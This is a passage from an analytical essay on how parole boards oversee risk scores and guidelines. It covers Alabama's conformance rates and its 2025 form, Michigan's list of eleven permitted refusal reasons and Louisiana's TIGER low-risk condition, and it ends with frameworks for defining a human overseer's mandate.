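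The value choice is harder to see in Alabama's form than in the federal grid. A serious crime counts against a prisoner as much as having a moderate rather than a low risk of reoffending, with no explanation. The notes describe all the headings as factors "associated or actuarially related to risk reduction", which suggests that severity is included as a predictor. The two points for a victim's opposition could also reflect danger, since the victim may know of threats, or respect for the victim's wishes. To avoid counting the same reason twice, an overseer has to know why the points were assigned.

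The form was also lenient. An applicant with a high-severity offence (2 points), a high risk score (3) and opposition to release (2) scores 7 if no other item adds points, and the guidelines suggest parole at that score. A reasonable board could think that this gives too little weight to both the danger the applicant poses and the punishment the offence deserves.

### How often the board refused

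In fiscal 2025, up to May, the three-member board granted parole in 21% of cases, while its guidelines recommended it in 79%, according to Alabama Political Reporter's *Board of Pardons and Paroles to hold hearings this week* (2025). The grant rate was lowest in April, when the board paroled 40 of 271 applicants (15%) and its official rate of conformance with the guidelines was 19%, according to Alabama Daily News' *Alabama's parole grant rate dips to lowest level in nearly two years* (2025). The grant rate later rose, and by the end of the fiscal year in September the board had paroled 589 of 2,562 people (23%), according to the Alabama Bureau of Pardons and Paroles' *September 2025 Monthly Statistical Report* (2025). The bureau is a separate agency that supervises people on parole and publishes the board's figures.

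The board's grant rate had once been much higher, at 53% in fiscal 2018, but sources disagree about how low it later fell. The best figure for fiscal 2023 (October 2022 to September 2023) is the official one of 312 grants in 3,791 decisions, or 8%. Alabama Public Radio (2024) also gives 8%. Alabama Daily News gives 10% for 2023, but that is the official rate for fiscal 2022, so the paper probably used the wrong year's figure. Yenah Lee, writing in the *Davis Vanguard*, gives 7%, based on a count kept by volunteers who watched hearings for the ACLU of Alabama, a civil liberties group. An observers' count, perhaps covering the calendar year, could easily differ from the official rate by a point.

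Cam Ward, the bureau's director, told Alabama Daily News in *Amid legislative pressure, Alabama parole board proposes new release guidelines* (2025) that sentencing reforms had removed many minor offenders from the state's prisons, and that a rate of 28% to 30% was now about right. This may explain part of the long decline and why the board could not return to 53%, but not the gap between the board's decisions and its guidelines, because the guidelines scored the same applicants that the board was refusing.

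### What the conformance rate measured

The bureau defines conformance as the percentage of cases in which the board's decision matched the guidelines, but its 2025 figures don't fit that definition. In September 2025 the board heard ten applicants who had made no reasonable effort to complete their programs. The guidelines recommended parole for two and refusal for eight, and the board refused all ten. Its decisions matched the guidelines in eight of the ten cases, but the report gives a conformance rate of 0%.

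The monthly rates for that year match a different calculation, the number of people the board paroled divided by the number the guidelines recommended for parole. In September as a whole, the board paroled 53 people and the guidelines recommended 144, and 53 divided by 144 is 37%, the published rate. In April, the guidelines recommended parole in 76% of the 271 cases, or about 206. The board paroled 40 people, and 40 divided by 206 gives the published 19%.

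This calculation does not count it as agreement when the board refused parole to people the guidelines also said to refuse. In April, the guidelines said to refuse about 65 people. If all 40 of the people paroled that month had favorable scores, the board agreed with its guidelines in about 105 of 271 cases, or 39%, which is twice the published figure. Over the whole year, actual agreement could have been as high as 44%, compared with the published 29%.

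The bureau seems to have calculated the rate differently in 2020. Its *Parole Guideline Conformance Rate by Month* (2020) gives figures for May 2020 of 9% granted, 78% recommended and 31% conformance. Dividing the grants by the recommendations would give 12%. But if everyone paroled had a favorable score, the board agreed with the guidelines on the 9% it paroled and on the 22% the guidelines recommended refusing, which makes 31%. So the apparent fall in conformance, from 48% in the summer of 2020 to 29% in fiscal 2025, may be almost entirely due to a change in how the rate was calculated.

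The main criticism of the board still stands. The guidelines recommended parole for 79% of applicants and the board granted it to 23%, so it must have refused at least 56% of all applicants against its own guidelines. But the 19% that newspapers and legislators quoted was a poor measure of how often the board departed from its guidelines.

### What a refusal can mean once severity has points

Suppose an applicant has a high-severity offence, faces opposition from the victim's family, and scores zero on everything else. The total is 4, well inside the range for parole, but the board refuses parole. Alabama's board can't explain the refusal by saying that the score left out the crime, because its guidelines already count the crime, the risk and the opposition. A board in New York could give that explanation, since the risk score and the seriousness of the crime are separate questions there.

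The board may have private information. The family might have brought a recent threatening letter, which matters far more than the 2 points for opposition. Departing from the score because of that letter would be ordinary error correction. But Alabama's hearings were badly designed for collecting such information, because prisoners could not attend their own. Hrynkiw reports in *Ala. parole board accepts new guidelines, will allow inmates to submit videos* that some lawyers recorded video statements for their clients, but that this was rare. Opponents of release could appear in person, so the board had a better chance of hearing facts that raised the risk than facts that lowered it.

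Some private information should favor the applicant. Carla Crowder, who runs the advocacy group Alabama Appleseed, told Alabama Daily News that many employers accept only online applications, which prisoners can't submit. An applicant who loses 2 points for having no release plan may have had no way to make one. An overseer who knows that should give those points less weight.

A board that refuses parole because the crime was serious may be double counting, because the form already scores seriousness. That objection is strongest when the board says nothing about the crime beyond what the form has scored, and weaker when the crime was unusually bad. In fiscal 2025, 1,488 of the 2,562 decisions (58%) concerned offences in the "high" category. A category that broad must contain very different crimes, yet the form gives them all 2 points, so a board that treats the worst of them more severely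 is adding a distinction the form leaves out.

A **stricter threshold** would mean that the board accepts the points but refuses people at a much lower total, perhaps 3 instead of 8. Such a board should still favor people with lower scores. The bureau's figures for fiscal 2025 make this hard to believe as the whole explanation:

| Group of applicants | Decisions | Granted |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 766 | 26% |
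| Moderate risk | 1,146 | 25% |
| High risk | 532 | 18% |
| Very high risk | 118 | 3% |
| Non-violent offence | 1,333 | 34% |
| Violent offence | 1,229 | 11% |

A moderate risk score adds 2 points, yet moderate-risk applicants were granted parole almost as often as low-risk ones. People with non-violent offences were granted parole at three times the rate of people with violent ones. *Parole applicants' low-risk status has little effect on outcomes* (Holmes, 2026) describes an ACLU analysis that also found that low risk made little difference, while opposition at the hearing sharply reduced an applicant's chances.

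These comparisons don't hold the offence constant. Low-risk applicants may be older people who committed violent crimes long ago, and opponents may be most likely to appear in the worst cases. If so, the board could be giving applicants some credit for low risk, which the seriousness of their crimes then offsets. Grant rates for people with both the same risk and the same offence would settle the question, but the bureau doesn't publish them.

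The figures best fit **disagreement with the guidelines**. The board seems to have thought that a violent crime should count for much more than 2 points. In any one case, this is hard to tell from double counting, since both add weight for a crime that already has points. But a board that disagrees with the weights can change them in public, and Alabama's board had that power and did not use it for several years. Leigh Gwathney, who chaired the board during the years of low grant rates, told legislators in 2024 that the guidelines predated her appointment and that she did not know who had set them or why. The board had considered revising them that February and had voted to leave them unchanged.

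State law gave applicants little help. The Alabama Code's *Standards for Release of Prisoners on Parole* (2026) allows release only if the board thinks the prisoner meets its criteria and guidelines. Meeting them doesn't guarantee release, and the board has always treated the guidelines as advice.

### The funding condition and the 2025 revision

Legislators from both parties complained that the board ignored its guidelines and had missed a legal deadline to review them every three years. Bills to restructure the board failed in 2025. But Senator Clyde Chambliss, a Republican, got an amendment into the state budget for 2026 that made part of the board's funding conditional on revising the guidelines. The board published a proposal in May, shortly after the budget became law.

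The condition required new guidelines but did not require the board to follow them. A board that refuses people its guidelines favor can close the gap between guidelines and decisions by releasing more of those people or by making the guidelines less favorable, and either would have satisfied the budget. Critics of the proposal told Alabama Political Reporter that it seemed meant to justify low grant rates. Some legislators also said that the scoring data behind it was "corrupted", according to Alabama Daily News' *New parole guidelines draw skepticism among Alabama lawmakers* (2025).

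The Alabama Board of Pardons and Paroles adopted its revised guidelines, *Form ABPP-2* (2025), in July 2025, in the same week that a new chair, Hal Nash, started work. They took effect on 14 September. In *Alabama Parole Board Releases Revised Guidelines* (2025), the board described the change in the weight of severity as "a small increase", but it looks larger in Hrynkiw's account of the points. A low-severity offence now counts 1 point against the applicant instead of none, and an offence in a new "very high" category counts 4. That category includes sex offences and felonies involving injury, and any crime with a victim must be rated at least "high". One violent breach of prison rules counts 3 points instead of 2. Applicants can also get credit for education.

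The bands changed too. A score of up to 5 now favors release, down from 7 in the earlier proposal, and a score of 9 or more favors refusal, up from 8. Scores of 6 to 8 are neutral, which is more lenient for people who score 8 but stricter for those who score 6 or 7.

The applicant in the earlier example had 4 points, 2 for severity and 2 for opposition. If the crime injured somebody, severity now adds 4, which brings the total to 6. The recommendation changes from clearly favoring parole to neutral, even though the applicant's risk has not changed. Unlike the extra months in the federal grid, which run out, the extra points stay on the form at every later hearing. The applicant can return to the favorable band only if opposition lessens or education credits lower the total enough.

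The revision is still an improvement in one respect. If the board believed that violent crimes deserved more weight, that belief is now on the form, where legislators can object to the number, rather than hidden in hundreds of separate refusals. The neutral band is harder to defend. For cases in the band, the board says it will be guided by the rest of the file and the hearing, which is sensible when a case is close. But no decision in the band counts as a departure, so the board doesn't have to explain any of them.

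### Agreement rose without more releases

The Alabama Bureau of Pardons and Paroles' *October 2025 Monthly Statistical Report* (2025) covers the first full month under the new form. The guidelines suggested parole in only 6% of cases, and the board's rate of agreement with them, now called concurrence, was 90%. The bureau's *June 2026 Monthly Statistical Report* (2026) gives similar figures for the fiscal year so far.

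| Period | Paroled | Guidelines favored parole | Published agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| May to July 2020 | 17% | 71% | 48% |
| April 2025 | 15% | 76% | 19% |
| Fiscal 2025 | 23% | 79% | 29% |
| October 2025 | 17% | 6% | 90% |
| Fiscal 2026, to June | 21% | 13% | 87% |

Published agreement between the board's decisions and its guidelines tripled between fiscal 2025 and 2026, while the share of people paroled fell slightly. Agreement rose because the guidelines were changed to match the board's decisions more closely, not because the board began following them more.

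If a board paroles 21 of 100 applicants and the guidelines favor parole for 79, the board's decisions can match the guidelines in at most 42 cases, the 21 it paroles and the 21 the guidelines favor refusing. If the guidelines are rewritten to favor parole for nobody, the same decisions match them in 79 cases. A high rate of agreement is therefore no evidence that a board has become more accurate, more lenient or more obedient unless the guidelines stayed the same.

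The bureau must also have changed its calculation again, because the old one, people paroled divided by people recommended, would give about 158% for fiscal 2026. In October the board paroled 54 of 309 people, or 17.5%, but the guidelines favored parole for only about 6%, so at least 11% of decisions were paroles that the guidelines had not suggested. If all of those counted as disagreement, the agreement rate could not have been higher than 89%. The bureau published 90%, so it must have left out cases in the neutral band or counted at least some of them as agreement, but it didn't report which.

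This has already confused people. The bureau's *November 2025 Monthly Statistical Report* (2025) shows overall agreement of 86% and, in a separate panel, 40%. Alabama Political Reporter's *Alabama parole grant rate remains low in November report* described the 40% as the share of favorable recommendations that the board followed, which is probably right. But it also said that in most hearings the board refused parole although the guidelines suggested release. The guidelines suggested release in only 9% of 224 cases, or about 20 people. If the board followed 40% of those recommendations, it refused parole to about 12 people.

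The new form may even be harsher than the board. Between October 2025 and June 2026, the board paroled 455 people, while the guidelines favored parole for fewer than 300, so at least 150 people were paroled with a neutral or unfavorable score. Some of these releases may have been good corrections of a form that now gives the original crime too much weight, but nobody outside the board can tell without knowing the reasons and how many of the scores were neutral. The grant rate reached 31% in May and then fell. For the fiscal year up to August, it was 20.3%, or 560 of 2,752, according to ALPRP's *Alabama Corrections Data & Accountability* (2026), an unofficial site that compiles the state's reports.

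The Legislature has since tried to change what the guidelines count. In 2026 it approved a bill that News From The States' *Criminal justice groups praise Alabama Legislature's parole reforms* describes as requiring the board to give positive consideration to work, education and a lower risk of reoffending. In the bill's text, the Alabama Legislature's *HB86*, the board "must" consider an applicant's work and education in prison but only "may" consider a low risk score. The bill also keeps the severity of the offence among the guidelines' factors. A second bill lets applicants speak to the board by video, which should give the board more of the favorable private information it used to miss.

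The board then proposed replacing its form again to comply with an amendment to the parole statutes, and took comments until 6 July 2026 (*Notice of Intended Action*, 2026). Another new form would make the published rates of agreement even harder to compare. The bureau could avoid this by scoring a sample of applicants on both the old and new forms and publishing the board's decisions next to both scores. Legislators could then see how much of any change in these rates came from the board and how much from the new form's points.

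## Laws that list the permitted reasons or remove the overseer in Michigan and Louisiana

Alabama's parole board could disregard its guidelines because they were legally advisory. Michigan and Louisiana have given scores more force. Michigan's 2018 law allows the board to deny parole to a prisoner with a favorable score only for a reason on a short list. Louisiana's 2024 law bars the board from granting parole to any prisoner with an unfavorable score.

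### Michigan's test for refusing a low-risk prisoner

A Michigan judge sets a minimum term using a grid that scores the crime, and the prisoner can get parole at any time after serving that term. The corrections department scores each applicant on age, criminal record, the offence, time served, and conduct and programs in prison. According to the State Appellate Defender Office's *Navigating Through the Appeal of A Parole Decision*, a total of +3 or more means a "high probability of parole", −13 or less means a low probability, and anything in between is average. Prisoners in the high-probability group must pose no more than a 5% risk of committing an assaultive offence, according to the Citizens Alliance on Prisons and Public Spending, a campaigning group.

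Since 1992 the board had needed "substantial and compelling reasons" to refuse these prisoners, but the law didn't define the phrase. The Michigan Court of Appeals (2017) accepted that the board could rely on subjective findings, such as a prisoner's social attitude. The campaign group Safe & Just Michigan complained in *Objective Parole Reform for Low-Risk Offenders* (2018) that refusals often seemed to depend on how individual members reacted to the crime. To support an earlier bill, the group had counted about 1,900 people with high-probability scores whom the board had kept past their minimum terms. The board's stated reasons included "inadequate insight" and "insufficient remorse", much like those in California and New Jersey.

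Under the Michigan Legislature's *Corrections Code of 1953*, as amended, a departure from the parole guidelines in either direction needs "substantial and compelling objective reasons stated in writing". The 2018 law added the word "objective" and limited the reasons for refusing a prisoner with a high probability of parole to a list of eleven.

| Permitted reason for refusal | What kind of reason it is |
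|---|---|
| Continuing misconduct or new convictions in prison | Information about risk |
| Refusal of programs ordered to reduce risk | Information about risk |
| A threat to harm somebody after release | Information about risk |
| Other conduct since sentencing that indicates high risk and that the guidelines haven't scored | Information about risk |
| A psychological evaluation from the past three years that indicates high risk | Information about risk |
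| Police suspicion in an unsolved case under active investigation | Information about risk, of uncertain quality |
| A pending felony charge, or another jurisdiction's request to hold the prisoner | Mostly a practical obstacle |
| Unfinished programs that the prisoner needs and can't take outside | Practical obstacle |
| An inadequate plan for release | Practical obstacle |
| Another law that forbids release | Practical obstacle |
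| Verified evidence of substantial harm to a victim that could not have been available at sentencing | Non-predictive value |

A threat is the listed reason closest to Meehl's broken leg, a fact that the score misses and that changes the prediction. Other reasons less clearly rest on information the score lacks. The guidelines already score conduct in prison, so a board that refuses parole because of misconduct may be counting it twice. The fourth reason avoids this by excluding anything the guidelines have scored, but the first has no such limit.

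The law gives prisoners a way to overcome most of the practical obstacles to parole. If the board refuses parole because of unfinished programs, the refusal can last no more than a year, and the prisoner is entitled to a new review within 30 days of finishing them. If the release plan is inadequate, the board has to explain in detail what is wrong with it.

The last reason is the only one that clearly lets in a value. Suppose doctors discover after the trial that a victim's injuries are permanent. The judge could not have counted this in the sentence, so the board would not be counting it twice. (Such evidence could also improve the forecast, if it showed that the attack was more violent than the court had realized.)

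A board member who accepts the forecast but thinks the crime deserves more punishment cannot cite any reason on the list. Virginia's three most common reasons for refusal would be unlawful here, as would New York's ground that release would deprecate the seriousness of the crime. Public anger and a victim's opposition don't count by themselves either. A lack of insight counts only if it appears in something the list accepts, such as a psychologist's finding of high risk.

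Such a narrow mandate makes sense partly because there are few errors to correct. The nonpartisan House Fiscal Agency's analysis of the bill, the Michigan Legislature's *Objective, Evidence-Based Parole* (2018), puts reoffending among high-probability prisoners at 3%. At that rate, 30 of every 1,000 such prisoners would reoffend. If a board refused parole to 100 of the 1,000, including all 30 who would reoffend, it would keep 70 people in prison unnecessarily. The rate for the whole group may be somewhat higher, because the figure presumably covers only people whom the board released.

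### How other values can still affect the decision

The offence is still part of the guidelines, so the department can give it more weight by changing the points. It could also raise the total needed for a high-probability score. The Michigan Legislature anticipated such changes and required the department to report them to lawmakers immediately. Reporting would make a revision like Alabama's easier to notice but wouldn't prevent it.

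The list also has no effect on a prisoner who scores +2. That score falls in the average group, where the board can refuse parole without a listed reason, even though the difference in risk between +2 and +3 is probably slight.

The board normally has to review a high- or average-probability prisoner every year after a refusal. Since a 2022 amendment, a majority of members can postpone the next review for up to five years if they find, among other things, that yearly reviews would cause further harm to a victim or the victim's family. This reason is unrelated to risk and can't justify the original refusal, but it can delay the release of a prisoner who would have persuaded the board a year later.

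Prosecutors can appeal when the board grants parole, while prisoners can use the prison grievance procedure only to dispute how officials calculated the score, according to the Michigan Legislative Council. In a case before the Michigan Court of Appeals (2023), a circuit judge had reversed the parole of a sex offender named Miller, who scored +3, partly because of the severity of the offence. The board granted parole again. The Michigan Supreme Court (2023) considered the case of a prisoner named McBrayer, who scored +11 and had already lost three grants of parole on appeal. Under the court's test, a judge first asks whether there are substantial and compelling reasons to refuse parole, and the grant stands if there are none.

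Both cases came under the old wording. The list of eleven reasons covers only people whose main offence dates from 12 December 2018 or later, and it excludes life sentences. Where it applies, no other reason should count at that first step, so it should restrain prosecutors and judges as well as the board. Someone who killed in 2019 and received a twenty-year minimum won't come before the board until about 2039. So far, the list can have applied only to people with fairly short minimum terms, who are not the prisoners most likely to prompt disagreement about what they deserve.

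### Parole rates before and after the list

The Michigan Senate Fiscal Agency's *Michigan Parole Data* (2023) shows the grant rate falling from 72% in 2017 to 43% in 2018 and 33% in 2021, which makes the list look like a failure. But the law can't have caused the first drop, because it took effect in the last three weeks of 2018 and didn't apply to anyone already in prison.

Most of that drop seems to come from a change in counting. The Senate agency's count of decisions rose from 14,629 in 2017 to 21,041 in 2018. In figures from the Michigan House of Representatives, the board's total actions fell over the same period, from 23,308 to 20,589. Paroles made up 45% of those actions in 2017, 44% in 2018 and 36% in 2022. The later decline looks real, but neither series separates high-probability prisoners under the new list from everyone else.

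More recent counts have the same limitation. The Michigan Department of Corrections (2025) recorded 5,287 paroles from January to October 2025, about 4% more than in the same months of 2024. The law was unlikely to have a large effect anyway, because it mostly codified what the board was already doing, according to WKAR's *Parole Rules Codified For Inmates With Low Risk To Re-Offend* (2018).

The annual report that the law requires would be a better measure, since it must break down refusals of high-probability prisoners by each of the eleven reasons. If the board began refusing many people convicted of violent crimes for "inadequate" release plans, but few others with similar plans, members would probably be using that reason in place of a forbidden one.

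### Louisiana's risk score as a condition for parole

Louisiana's score is called TIGER, for Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry. With a federal grant, the state corrections department and researchers at Louisiana State University (LSU) developed it to identify the prisoners who most needed treatment, counseling and job training. LSU reported in 2021 that parole officers were also using it to decide whom to supervise most closely.

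The parole board began considering the scores in 2018. In 2024 Governor Jeff Landry signed a law under which the board may grant parole only to prisoners who meet five conditions. The Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest Act 11 (SB 5)* (2024) lists them:

- no major disciplinary offence in the 36 months before the parole eligibility date
- 100 hours of pre-release programming, if the prison offers it
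- substance abuse treatment, where applicable
- a literacy, education or job skills program, or a high school equivalency certificate
- a low-risk rating from a validated tool approved by the head of the corrections department

The low-risk condition was already in the old law, as the Louisiana Legislature's *2013 Louisiana Laws* (2013) shows. A prisoner who met it and the other listed conditions could get parole by majority vote, while anyone else needed a unanimous vote. The new law requires both the conditions and a unanimous vote, so a low risk score no longer reduces the number of votes needed, and a high one rules out parole.

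ProPublica and Verite News reported in 2025 that about 13,000 people, nearly half of Louisiana's prisoners, had moderate or high risk ratings, though not all of them would otherwise have been eligible for parole. Seven national experts said that no other state used risk scores to automatically exclude large numbers of prisoners from parole.

The law gives no percentage for "low risk", so the threshold is wherever the categories divide in TIGER, a tool designed for another purpose. When prison officials used TIGER to assign treatment, wrongly rating somebody a moderate risk might have led the state to provide a few unnecessary classes. The same mistake can now keep a prisoner in prison for years longer, so there is no reason to expect the same cut-off to suit both decisions.

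### Two prisoners with the same rating

Calvin Alexander was 70, nearly blind and in a wheelchair as his September 2024 parole hearing approached. He had served more than half of a 20-year sentence for drug offences. He had taken anger management classes, learned a trade and enrolled in drug treatment, and his disciplinary record was clean. Two months before the hearing, officials wrote to tell him that TIGER had rated him a moderate risk and that he was no longer eligible for parole.

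ProPublica reports that the tool considers a person's crimes, work history, age at first arrest, marijuana convictions and earlier parole revocations, but nothing the prisoner has done in prison to change. Alexander had once violated parole by drinking and staying out after curfew, and such violations weigh heavily in the score. He can't change that violation or his age at first arrest. Four of the law's five conditions depend on effort or good behavior, but a prisoner can meet all four and still fail because of the fifth, the risk score.

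Even if the rating is right on average, some people with the same rating are less likely to reoffend than others. Suppose 40 of 100 people with a moderate rating would reoffend, but only 10 of the 50 among them who have done well in treatment. A board that knew about the treatment could release those 50, whose risk is 20%, but Louisiana's law requires it to turn away all 100.

The board had more freedom in 2021, when it considered Alonzo Allen, who had the same rating as Alexander and a similar record, including two parole revocations. The warden praised Allen's work on his addiction, and a board member asked Allen whether the instrument might be wrong. The board voted unanimously to parole him. Nearly four years later he was sober, was working full time as a truck driver and had not violated his parole.

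One success doesn't prove that the score was wrong, since many people with a moderate risk never reoffend. The board also might not have released Alexander. His disabilities would make many crimes difficult, but selling drugs less so. At a hearing, the board could have considered this, and also whether a sick man of 70 deserved mercy even if the rating was right. Now only the governor can release him on either ground, by granting clemency.

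The formula may also be unfair in ways a board could have noticed. Megan Stevenson, one of the researchers who studied Virginia's judges, told ProPublica that counting past employment penalizes people who grew up where jobs were scarce. Drug convictions raise a similar problem, because Black people use illegal drugs at about the same rate as white people but are arrested for it more often. A board member who knew how heavily police patrolled a prisoner's neighborhood might have given less weight to an old marijuana conviction.

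Senator Patrick McMath, the bill's author, argued that hopeless applications were delaying deserving ones, but the number of cases before the board had already fallen by 40% between 2016 and 2023. A better argument for the law is the evidence that officials often make forecasts worse when they depart from a formula. Some members had also already been refusing everyone with a moderate or high rating, and a uniform rule at least stopped the outcome for these prisoners from depending on which members heard their case. But the evidence about forecasts also supports making the board follow the score when it is low, which Louisiana does not require.

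### The board can still refuse people rated low-risk

The two states' laws give their boards almost opposite powers:

| What the score indicates | Michigan, for offences the list covers | Louisiana |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Board may refuse only for a listed reason | Board may refuse without a listed reason, and one vote is enough |
| Neither clearly | Board decides | No parole |
| Refusal | Board may grant parole for objective reasons in writing | No parole |

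Michigan keeps a human mainly to correct the forecast and limits which values can justify keeping a low-risk prisoner inside. In Louisiana, the board can neither correct the score nor show mercy when the rating is moderate or high. For people rated low-risk, the Louisiana Legislature's *RS 15:574.2* still has the board consider the circumstances of the offence and the prisoner's attitude, and lets victims, the district attorney and the attorney general testify. The board can therefore depart from the score only by refusing to release someone rated low-risk.

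Tyrone Charles, aged 53, came before a three-member panel in July 2025 after three decades in prison for an armed robbery he committed as a young man. Under the new conditions, he must have had a low-risk rating. Two members voted to release him, but the third, Steve Prator, voted no, which blocked the release. Prator had been the Shreveport police chief when his detectives investigated the robbery. He may have doubted the rating or thought the crime deserved more time, and the law allows him to vote no for either reason.

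A panel that has to be unanimous can't grant parole more often than its strictest member votes for it. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that Prator and another Landry appointee, Carolyn Stapleton, had each voted for parole in only about 21% of their cases. Since the board assigns members at random, a prisoner's chances depend heavily on which members hear the case.

In Landry's first two years, the board held 714 hearings and paroled 185 people. In the two years before, it held 1,785 and paroled 858. The drop in hearings explains only part of the decline, because the share of hearings that ended in parole also fell, from 48% to 26%. The later period includes seven months before the new law took effect, and the board's director says that earlier reforms had released many nonviolent prisoners, leaving harder cases. Five of the seven members were also new, so these figures can't isolate the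 effect of the score or of unanimity.

The Louisiana Legislature's *RS 15:574.4.1* allows the parole board to take back even a unanimous grant before the prisoner leaves, "for any reason deemed appropriate". Prisoners generally can't appeal a refusal, but a victim, district attorney or attorney general can appeal a grant if the board failed to give proper notice of the hearing. The appeal suspends the release.

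### Whether the Louisiana rule can apply to old sentences

The Constitution forbids states from increasing the punishment for a crime after someone has committed it. Sonja Starr, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told ProPublica that the TIGER rule appears to do this, because the chance of parole has traditionally been part of the sentence and prisoners can't lower their scores. Krug made a related argument in New Jersey and lost.

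Louisiana precedent is also unfavorable. The Louisiana Court of Appeal (2012) rejected a similar challenge by a prisoner, Holmes, because the change affected only how his parole eligibility was calculated and did not add a penalty. A lawyer could distinguish that case by arguing that the TIGER rule removes the chance of parole entirely for people who can't change their rating. Courts do not appear to have ruled on that argument.

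Louisiana's legislature amended the parole statute twice in 2025 and left the low-risk condition in place. In May 2026, Webster, Maldonado and Alcantara (2026), in *Louisiana’s Tough-on-Crime Policies Stand to Cost Taxpayers Millions More*, still described the algorithm as holding much of the board's power. But the state has abolished parole, with a few exceptions, for offences committed since August 2024 (Louisiana Legislature's *Parole ineligibility* (2024)). The condition therefore applies mainly to people with older crimes, whose number will fall as they die or finish their sentences. Michigan's list applies only to newer crimes, so it will cover more prisoners each year.

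## What the cases imply for writing an overseer's mandate

Neither Michigan's legislature nor Louisiana's explained what a human overseer should add to a score. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue in *Humans in the Loop* that this omission is common. Legislators who worry about an algorithm often add a person to the process without deciding what the person is for, so nobody can tell whether the person is doing the job.

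The three law professors list nine roles for a human overseer. The overseer can correct the system, take over when it fails, give reasons for the decision, protect the dignity of the person it affects, or take responsibility for the outcome. The other four roles are to show that somebody has done something about automation, to slow the process down, to preserve a job, and to help people use the system. One parole board can fill several of these roles at once, but they require different powers and knowledge. A board member who corrects errors must be able to change the outcome. A member who only explains the outcome must understand the score but doesn't need the power to change the result, and a member who is there only to take the blame doesn't need that power or an understanding of the score.

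The corrective role that Crootof and colleagues describe includes catching plain mistakes, such as those made when Michigan let a computer system accuse people of unemployment fraud. An audit found that 93% of the accusations were wrong, compared with 44% when a human reviewed them. But Crootof and colleagues also call it correction when a human adjusts a statistically accurate prediction because it reflects a bias that conflicts with social values, which is value injection. A statute that tells a board to "correct" a risk score therefore leaves the main question open unless it also specifies whether an accurate score can need correcting.

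Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, use "corrective" in another sense. They call a human's involvement constitutive if the process can't produce a decision without it, and corrective if the process runs by itself and the human can step in to change the result. They compare the first to a gate and the second to a switch. A judge who uses a risk score when deciding on parole acts as a gate, as do most of the overseers in the earlier cases, because nobody goes free until they act. The English justice secretary's power to refer a release to the High Court works like a switch, since the release goes ahead unless the secretary intervenes.

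The distinction between a gate and a switch concerns who has to act and doesn't settle which reasons they may act on. New Jersey's board is a gate and may base its decision only on a forecast. The English referral power is a switch, and its use depends partly on public confidence. A legislature has to specify both who must act and which reasons count. The first choice matters when an overseer is slow or undecided, because a prisoner behind a gate stays in prison until the overseer acts.

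### The cases compared

| Case | What the score or guideline counts | What the overseer may decide | Has another body settled desert? | Direction of departures | How to audit them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bail in a mid-Atlantic city | Missed court dates, new arrests | Risk only | Not relevant before trial | Both | Compare misconduct at equal release rates |
| New Jersey parole | Reoffending | Risk only | Yes, except for some older sentences | Refusals, in the leading cases | Judges check whether the facts support the forecast |
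| California parole | Danger, as psychologists rate it | Present danger | The board sets a base term separately | Refusals, in the leading cases | Judges check the link to present danger |
| New York parole | Reoffending and needs | Risk, public welfare, seriousness | Partly, in the minimum term | Both, against a research ranking | Review reasons, follow later arrests |
| Virginia sentencing | Reoffending | Punishment and risk | No | Both; lenient to the young, harsher to Black defendants | Compare people with the same score and judge |
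| Life sentences in England and Wales | Serious harm | Board: risk. Ministers: public confidence at some stages | Yes, in the minimum term | Refusals by ministers | Courts review the reasons |
| Federal parole grid | Risk and seriousness, on separate axes | Exceptional cases | Largely, in the grid | Either; most decisions stayed in range | Review written reasons |
| Alabama parole | Risk, seriousness, opposition and conduct, added together | Almost anything | Partly, in the points | Mostly refusals until the 2025 form | Score people on the old and new forms |
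| Michigan parole | Risk, offence and conduct | Eleven reasons to refuse a high scorer | Mostly, in the minimum term | No clear figures | Count refusals by reason |
| Louisiana parole | Reoffending | Whether to refuse low-risk people | No rule settles this | Refusals only | Compare randomly assigned members |

The column on desert is the most useful one for drafting a mandate. It shows where a board that gives extra weight to seriousness would probably count it twice, and where a law against considering desert would leave it unassessed.

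Overseers also have an incentive to record whichever reason is easiest to defend, such as danger in New Jersey or the crime in New York. A legislature that wants honest records should therefore avoid making one kind of reason much easier to defend than another.

### Limiting the overseer to prediction

The best argument for a prediction-only mandate is that it lets people check how well the overseer performs. The finding that most bail judges did worse than their tool depended on the law giving judges a single aim.

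Such a mandate also needs a threshold. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, the paper by the economist Ruqing Xu that showed how a better-informed overseer can make worse decisions, gives an exact condition for when handing over a decision is worthwhile. Xu assumes that the overseer may learn one of two things about a prisoner. Handing over the decision beats following the score only if the two resulting estimates fall on opposite sides of both the official threshold and the overseer's own.

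Suppose the official threshold is 10% and the overseer's is 5%, and that each of the two possible estimates is equally likely.

| Score | Overseer's possible estimates | Following the score | Overseer's decisions | Effect of handing over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 3% or 21% | Refuse everyone | Release at 3%, refuse at 21% | Better |
| 12% | 7% or 17% | Refuse everyone | Refuse everyone | None |
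| 8% | 7% or 9% | Release everyone | Refuse everyone | Worse |

In the second row, the interview yields useful information because the legislature would want to release the people at 7%, but the overseer is too cautious to act on it. Private information has to be strong enough to outweigh the disagreement about thresholds, and an impression of somebody's manner at a hearing rarely is.

A legislature could use this result to let the overseer decide only cases with certain scores. Rambachan's estimates for New York City also support this approach, since they favored replacing judges only at the extremes of risk. But Xu's model assumes that the legislature knows the overseer's threshold and that the legislature's own aims are right. If the legislature wants a board's judgment about mercy, it may want the board because their aims differ.

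The main failure of this design is the one in New Jersey, where members who care about punishment can justify their decisions by citing danger. A numerical threshold would make that harder but wouldn't prevent it.

### Letting the overseer decide several aims openly

An open mandate, like New York's, lets a board member who thinks a prisoner deserves more time say so. It suits decisions in which several aims are unsettled, and it allows for facts that a rule would leave out, such as how mature a particular 19-year-old is. But it sets no limit on how much weight a member gives each aim, so a member can defend a decision based on a bad forecast as a value judgment.

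Ben Green doubts that officials can do this kind of balancing at all. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* surveys 41 policies. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input. Green argues that none of these approaches reliably protects people, because overseers seldom do what the policies call for.

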